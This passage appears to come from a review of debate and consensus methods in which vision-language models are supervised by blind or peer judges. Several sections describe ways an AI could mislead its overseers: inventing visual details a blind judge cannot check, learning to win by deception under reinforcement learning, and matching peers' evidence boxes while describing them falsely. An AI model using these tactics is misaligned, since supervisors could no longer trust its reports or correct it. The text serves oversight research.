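The preprint's abstract describes "weaker" models supervising "stronger" ones. The published abstract replaces this with "blind" models supervising "sighted" ones, which is more accurate. The judge can't see, but it has over four times as many parameters as each debater and has been trained specifically to reason. (The published conclusion still calls the judges "weaker, blind".)

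On a geometry question from MathVista, the debaters can see the diagram and the blind judge can't, but the judge may be much better at working out the answer once the debaters have described the diagram. Supervising a highly capable AI system would be closer to the reverse, with a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. This difference affects what the experiment can show.

Like the pixel game, the experiment tests an information gap. But the judge's greater reasoning ability may also have contributed to the gains, especially on MMMU and MathVista, where many questions need calculation or specialist knowledge.

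### The baselines that are missing

The most important comparison missing from Adhikari and Lapata's paper is between debate and the judge answering alone. They don't report how often the judge is right when it sees only the question and its possible answers. Kenton and colleagues included such a baseline for every task, and used it as the benchmark for debate on questions about hidden texts.

A language model may be able to answer some of these questions without the image. One MMMU example in Adhikari and Lapata asks how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A model that remembers the formula of saccharin, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the answer is four, because the carbon and oxygen each run out after four molecules. If the judge gets this question right after a debate, the debaters may have contributed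 nothing. Other examples, such as which of two regions in a graph is larger, can't be answered without the picture. How much of the 59% the judge could have achieved alone depends on the mix of the two kinds of question.

A second baseline would give the judge the question and the two image descriptions, without any arguments. If accuracy barely fell, the arguments would be adding little to the descriptions. A third would give the judge both models' opening arguments without the second round, to test whether replying to an opponent helps. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting their debates from three rounds to one, but their debaters were copies of a single model and their judge could see the image.

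Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't settle these questions, because the judge gets descriptions of the picture from two different models in a debate but from only one in a consultancy. Two models that make different mistakes give the judge more information than one, even if they never respond to each other, so the gain over consultancy could come from having a second description. To measure the effect of the argument itself, researchers could show the judge the transcripts of two separate consultancies, one with each model, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy after a debate.

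With four models answering each question, a supervisor could accept the most common answer without any judge, which would take less computation. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on text by Huang and colleagues, which found that discussion among language models was no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. Those discussions had no judge, so the result may not apply here, but comparing the blind judge with a majority vote would show whether the judge improves accuracy enough to justify the considerable computation it requires.

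### Descriptions that nobody can check

According to the judge's instructions, the debaters "can only include premises that they observe from the image", but nothing enforces this. A debater can describe an object that isn't there, and the judge has no pixel, quotation or other piece of the image to check the claim against. As with the uncovered coin, the judge must decide by how the two accounts sound.

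Adhikari and Lapata print one debate in which both debaters contradict themselves. The image is a map of the United States on which darker shades mean more hospital beds per million people, and the question compares New Jersey with Georgia. In the first round, debater A says that Georgia looks darker and debater B says that New Jersey does. In the second round, the debaters swap claims but keep their original answers.

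Both debaters have contradicted themselves about which state is darker. The blind judge is instructed to penalize contradictions, but this counts against both sides equally and doesn't reveal the answer. A judge that could see one true pixel from each state could settle the dispute.

The contradiction is at least visible in the transcript. A more capable debater would stick to one false colour and add convincing detail, which the credibility criterion rewards. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can lead the judge to a false conclusion with an invented description. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image or tying the arguments more closely to visual evidence. Debates in which models mark the parts of the image they discuss are one way to do this.

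Rewarding the debaters for winning would make the problem more pressing. Adhikari and Lapata propose reinforcement learning as future work, but they have only trained models to imitate the judge's explanations. If the reward came from a blind judge, a debater could raise its score by inventing details, because the judge could not check them and the opponent, who can see they are false, could only say so. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Both image experiments may therefore underestimate how persuasive a system trained to win would be.

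### What the two experiments add to each other

Adhikari and Lapata say that, as far as they know, they are the first to study debate in multimodal settings and whether it could let blind models supervise sighted ones. The first part of this claim is too broad. The abstract of Kenton and colleagues' NeurIPS 2024 paper already lists multimodal reasoning among its tasks, and both studies use questions from MMMU. Adhikari and Lapata cite that paper but describe it only as debate about long texts. Their use of a blind model to judge vision-language models does go beyond it, although the pixel game already had a judge who couldn't see the picture.

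The two experiments follow the pattern in the text literature. Debate was better than relying on any one of the models when the judge couldn't see the image, but not clearly better than direct answering when the judge could. However, the experiments differed in too many other ways to attribute this difference to whether the judge saw the image. Kenton and colleagues had copies of one model argue assigned positions on questions with two answer options. Adhikari and Lapata paired different models, let them defend their own answers and kept the original answer options, on questions selected because the models disagreed.

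Neither experiment varied the judge's strength on images, but results on text suggest that it matters. On questions without a hidden passage, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, a seven-billion-parameter model, did worse after a debate than when it answered alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in its 2026 experiments on code and logic, debate improved on the baselines only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. A blind judge may need to be fairly capable just to keep track of two conflicting accounts of a picture. Running the same image debates with judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters would show how much of the 59% depends on using a large judge.

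A natural next test would use human judges. Carro and colleagues' debates on little-known scientific subjects helped people more reliably than they helped weaker language models, so a text-only model may not judge a transcript as a person would. People are also easy to blind, since the experimenter only has to withhold the picture. The same participants could answer some questions from the text alone, others from the two descriptions and others after a full debate, which would also supply the missing baselines.

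## Arguments that point to parts of the image

Adhikari and Lapata's blind judge could not check whether the objects in a debater's description were in the picture. One remedy is to make debaters attach each claim to a part of the image that someone else can look at. In *Debate with Images*, models argue over whether another model's reply about a picture was misleading, and they cite parts of the picture as evidence. In other systems, several models show each other the regions they are relying on while they work towards a shared answer.

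### Looking for deception

*Debate with Images*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats a model as deceptive if it understands a picture but gives a misleading answer about it. The model may hide an important fact it noticed, exaggerate what it can see, or invent details. A model that misreads the picture and reports what it thinks it saw has only made a mistake.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a used car with rust on the rear wheel arch and asks an assistant whether the bodywork is sound. One model misses the rust and says yes. Another spots it but says yes because the user seems keen to buy. Their replies may be identical, so comparing them with the photograph won't show which model was mistaken and which was deceptive. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what each model saw, such as its answer to a direct question about rust.

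The paper presents MM-DeceptionBench, a collection of image-based situations that tests vision-language models for this behaviour, and a debate method in which several AI agents examine the same case from opposing viewpoints. Each agent must support its claims with concrete visual evidence. In the car example, one agent might mark the wheel arch and argue that the reply hid the rust, while another argues that the stain is mud. According to the paper, debate helps expose misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss.

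Deciding whether a model deceived someone differs from deciding which answer is true. In the pixel games, one player defends a false digit, and the judge only has to reject it. In a debate about deception, the agents discuss an existing reply, and they have to show both that it is false and that the model knew it was false. The wheel arch shows that there is rust in the photograph, but no part of the photograph can show that the model noticed it. A judge that called every false reply deceptive would catch every lie of this kind but also accuse every model that had made an honest mistake.

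The right answers are also harder to obtain. Someone wrote each MNIST digit and knew which one it was, but people have to judge whether a reply was deceptive. Researchers therefore need to measure how well an automatic judge agrees with human labels, and the plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If people label 80 of 100 replies deceptive, a judge that always answers "deceptive" agrees with them 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

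κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that always answers "deceptive", p_o and p_e are both 0.8, so κ is 0.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, used the debate method to answer questions about images rather than to detect deception. It was one of several baselines they ran on six benchmarks, scored by the share of correct answers. They describe it as an attempt to tie answers more closely to the image by zooming in, and report that it performed poorly. This is weak evidence against using it to detect deception, since a method can be good at finding fault with a reply and bad at producing one. It does suggest that zooming in on regions is not enough to make models answer more accurately.

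### How an opponent could use a marked region

The three kinds of misleading answer call for different replies. If the assistant hides the rust, an opponent only has to mark it.

If the assistant invents something, the opponent has to show that it is missing. Irving and colleagues' rule against revealing black pixels made this impossible in the digit game, but a crop can show an empty area. For example, if the assistant falsely says there is an inspection sticker on the windscreen, the opponent can show a crop of the bare glass. The assistant could then say that the sticker is somewhere else, so the opponent should first make it say exactly where the sticker is, as Bob had to do with Alice's green pixel.

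If the assistant exaggerates, for example by claiming to read the mileage on a blurred dashboard, an enlarged crop shows that the digits are illegible. But an honest model might also guess the number and believe its guess, so exaggeration is the hardest case to tell from an honest mistake.

All three replies work only if the judge can look at the region. Marking a region just gives a blind judge another claim it can't check.

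### Discussion until the models agree

"Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a method in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A vote or a final model then combines the results. The table shows how the typical form of this method differs from debate as a method of supervision.

| | Debate before a judge | Discussion to consensus |
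|---|---|---|
| Who sees the image | The players, and sometimes the judge | Every model |
| How a model succeeds | By convincing the judge that its opponent is wrong | There is no winner; the group tries to answer correctly |
| What happens when models disagree | They keep arguing for their own answers | They may change their answers |
| What a good result shows | A judge can pick out the truth although someone argues against it | Several models together answer better than one |

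In *iMAD* (2025), one debater takes the affirmative side and another the negative, though either may agree with the other or propose a new option. A judge, who also receives the image, decides. The debaters are instructed to "justify from the image" and the judge to check accuracy against it, but the instructions don't require debaters to mark the region they mean.

In *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025), some models act as solvers and propose answers, while others act as reflectors, which check the answers, give each a weight and write feedback. The program then combines their outputs with a modified version of the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates how reliable each source is from how often it agrees with the others, without knowing the right answers. The standard form of the algorithm assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. If three models tend to make the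 same mistakes, the algorithm will treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

### Agreeing on the answer but not on the evidence

In most of these methods, the models exchange only text. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that agree on an answer also looked at the same part of the picture. They used 300 questions from MMVP, a benchmark that depends on fine visual detail, and three vision-language models from different developers (Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and InternVL3.5). Each model answered on its own and drew boxes around the regions that supported its answer.

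Wang and colleagues compared boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 30 pixels to the right of the other, share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so their IoU is 0.54. A shift of 50 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. Wang and colleagues counted the evidence as aligned if the boxes of every pair of models had an IoU above 0.4. When the models disagreed, the majority answer counted as the group's.

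| Answers | Boxes | Questions | Group's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | Aligned | 107 | 92 (86.0%) |
| All three agree | Not aligned | 85 | 66 (77.6%) |
| Models disagree | Aligned | 0 | – |
| Models disagree | Not aligned | 108 | 57 (52.8%) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy consensus requires models to share visual evidence as well as agree on an answer. The table supports this only weakly. Among the questions on which all three models agreed, the groups with and without aligned boxes differ in accuracy by 8.3 points, with 15 errors in one group and 19 in the other. If alignment made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time. Easy questions could also explain the gap, because a picture with one obvious object leads models to box that object and to answer correctly.

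Disagreement about the answer is a much clearer warning of error than disagreement about the boxes. A supervisor who checked only the 108 questions on which the models gave different answers would find 51 of the group's 85 errors. Also checking the 85 questions with the same answer but different boxes would find 19 more. About 22% of those shared answers were wrong, compared with 14% where the boxes also matched, so comparing boxes helps a supervisor decide which answers to check, but only a little.

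The 15 errors with aligned boxes matter most for supervision, because three models from different developers pointed to the same place and gave the same wrong answer.

### Making the models compare what they see

Wang and colleagues built a method on this idea, called EAGLE, which needs no training. It answers a question in five steps.

1. A small language model reads the question, without the image, and decides what kind of evidence it needs: one object, several objects and their relation, the whole scene, or an exact reading such as a number or a line of text.
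2. Each of the three vision-language models gives an answer, a short explanation, boxes around the supporting regions, and one claim about what those regions show.
3. The program checks whether the answers match and whether the evidence does. If all three answers and all the evidence match, it stops and returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, each model looks at the image again, with its own earlier output, the others' outputs and the results of the check, and may revise its answer.
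5. If the models still don't fully agree, the program picks an answer using the votes and the evidence.

The first step is needed because models given only a general instruction to mark their evidence produce boxes that can't be compared. Asked for the colour of a car, one model might box the whole street, another several vehicles and a third just part of the car. Asked where a cat is relative to some shoes, one might box the cat and another the shoes.

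The check in the third step is stricter than the one in the MMVP test. Every box from either model must match one of the other model's boxes. If one model boxes the cat and the shoes and the other boxes only the cat, the check fails because the box around the shoes has no match. The models' claims must also be compatible, because two models can describe overlapping regions in incompatible ways, as Wang and colleagues note. A language model with one billion parameters judges compatibility from the text of the claims.

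Wang and colleagues tested EAGLE on six benchmarks. For two of the three model families, they used larger versions than many earlier debate experiments had. The table shows each method's average accuracy and average number of vision-language model calls per question. ReConcile is a round-table discussion between different models, and DART uses external image tools when models disagree.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Model calls per question |
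|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then a vote | 69.64 | 4.29 |
| Discussion, then a judge | 69.08 | 5.28 |
| ReConcile | 69.24 | 4.34 |
| DART | 70.15 | 5.32 |
| EAGLE | 72.69 | 4.09 |

The best single model, Qwen3-VL, averaged 66.28% when asked to reason step by step. EAGLE beat it by 6.4 points and DART by 2.5. If no question had more than one revision, the 4.09 calls imply that about 36% of questions needed a second round.

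On V*Bench, which tests whether models can find small details in large images, GLM alone scored 33.51% and EAGLE scored 32.98%. A group can therefore do slightly worse than its best member, but a supervisor would need the right answers to know which member is best.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of EAGLE one at a time on four of the six benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 80.70% to 77.45% when models described their evidence only in words, without boxes. Discussion followed by a vote averages 77.98% on the same four benchmarks, so EAGLE has no advantage over ordinary discussion without the boxes. Removing the first step, which chooses the kind of evidence, lowered accuracy by nearly as much (3.18 points).

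In the last step, the program goes through the answers from most to least popular and accepts the first that has at least two supporters with matching evidence. If there is none, it takes the most popular answer. With three models, at most one answer can have two supporters, so matching or mismatched boxes can never overturn a majority. They can affect the outcome only when all three models give different answers, through a tie-breaking rule.

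Replacing this step with a simple vote lowered accuracy by 1.4 points even on MME, where the questions are yes-or-no, so three models can't normally split three ways. The drop may come from random variation between runs or from a detail of the program that the rule leaves out. Either way, differences of about one point in these tests are hard to interpret. Removing the boxes lowered accuracy more, by 2.0 to 4.8 points depending on the benchmark.

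In one example from the paper, the models are asked the colour of a backpack carried by a person in the left corner. GLM and InternVL box the backpack and answer grey. Qwen's box also includes a white chair near the person, and it answers white. It changes its answer to grey after receiving the others' boxes. Wang and colleagues present this as a case where visual evidence achieves more than a vote could, but a vote in the first round would also have given grey. Qwen may have re-examined the image and corrected its mistake, or it may have followed the majority, and the final answer would be the same either way.

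### When the group pulls a model away from the truth

Nguyen and colleagues call the second possibility groupthink, in which a model abandons a correct answer to match confident peers who are describing something that isn't there. They argue that images make this worse because a model that receives a picture at too low a resolution can't check what the others claim to see. But higher resolution doesn't always help. In their example, a dense chart needs twice the standard scale, while a simple picture needs only half, and questions about the simple picture become harder to answer at twice the scale.

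Their method, DREAM, first has each model answer alone at a different resolution, and uses these answers to decide which resolution or mix of resolutions each model will receive. It measures a model's uncertainty by its average negative log-likelihood:

ANLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(token t)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response and p(token t) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token, given everything before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the ANLL is about 0.11, and at 0.6 it is about 0.51. A lower value means higher model confidence in the wording.

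DREAM records this uncertainty value for each model in every round of discussion. If the value in the last round exceeds the model's lowest earlier value by more than half the standard deviation of its values over all rounds, DREAM gives the final judge the answer from that earlier round instead of the last one. For example, if the values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, the standard deviation is about 0.13 and the threshold is about 0.07. The last value is 0.30 above the first, so DREAM uses the first answer.

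With only two rounds, any rise exceeds this threshold. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them, so the threshold is always a quarter of the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.5% to 3.2% over other discussion methods. The approach fits Wang and colleagues' finding that EAGLE did best with one round of revision and got worse with more. But uncertainty about wording is an indirect sign of error. A model that confidently describes an object that isn't in the image has a low ANLL, so DREAM would protect its answer as readily as a correct one.

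Like Adhikari and Lapata's debates, the consensus results are of limited use for studying supervision because no model tries to mislead anyone. A system trying to deceive its supervisor could box the same region as its peers and describe it falsely. If the peers were copies of that system, they could all give the same false description, and their evidence would match. In a debate before a judge, at least one model gains by pointing out the false description.

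### What a marked region guarantees

If a program crops the original image file, the judge sees real pixels, as in the digit game, but far more of them at once. When the crop shows the wheel arch, the judge won't believe a claim that it is a headlight.

The description that comes with the crop can still be wrong. The stain could be rust or mud, just as the black patch in the photograph game could be a cat's nose or a dog's chest. Recognising what a region shows is easy in a picture of a car but much harder in a chest X-ray. If one doctor says a pale patch is a tumour and another says it is a scar, a judge with no medical training will learn little from seeing the patch.

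A debater who chooses which region to show also chooses what to leave out, such as an object that gives a sense of size or the second half of a sign. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small version of a chart permanently loses details, and a debater could similarly mark the right part of a contract but show it too small to read. An opponent can respond by showing a wider or sharper view of the same region, if the rules allow enough turns.

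A box also doesn't prove that the model used that part of the picture to reach its answer. Wang and colleagues call the boxes the regions that models rely on, but a model generates its boxes as part of its output, just like its explanation, and could produce boxes that fit an answer it reached in some other way. One check would be to blank out the boxed region and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that region the first time, although it could also have found the answer elsewhere in the picture once the region was hidden.

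*Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* uses a related test to find which models in a group are hallucinating. It alters the image and checks whether each model can identify the change. The same test could help show that a model knew its claim was false, which marked regions can't prove. If a model correctly reports that someone has added rust to a photograph, it can see the rust. If it then tells a buyer that the bodywork in the altered photograph is sound, misreading becomes a much less likely explanation.
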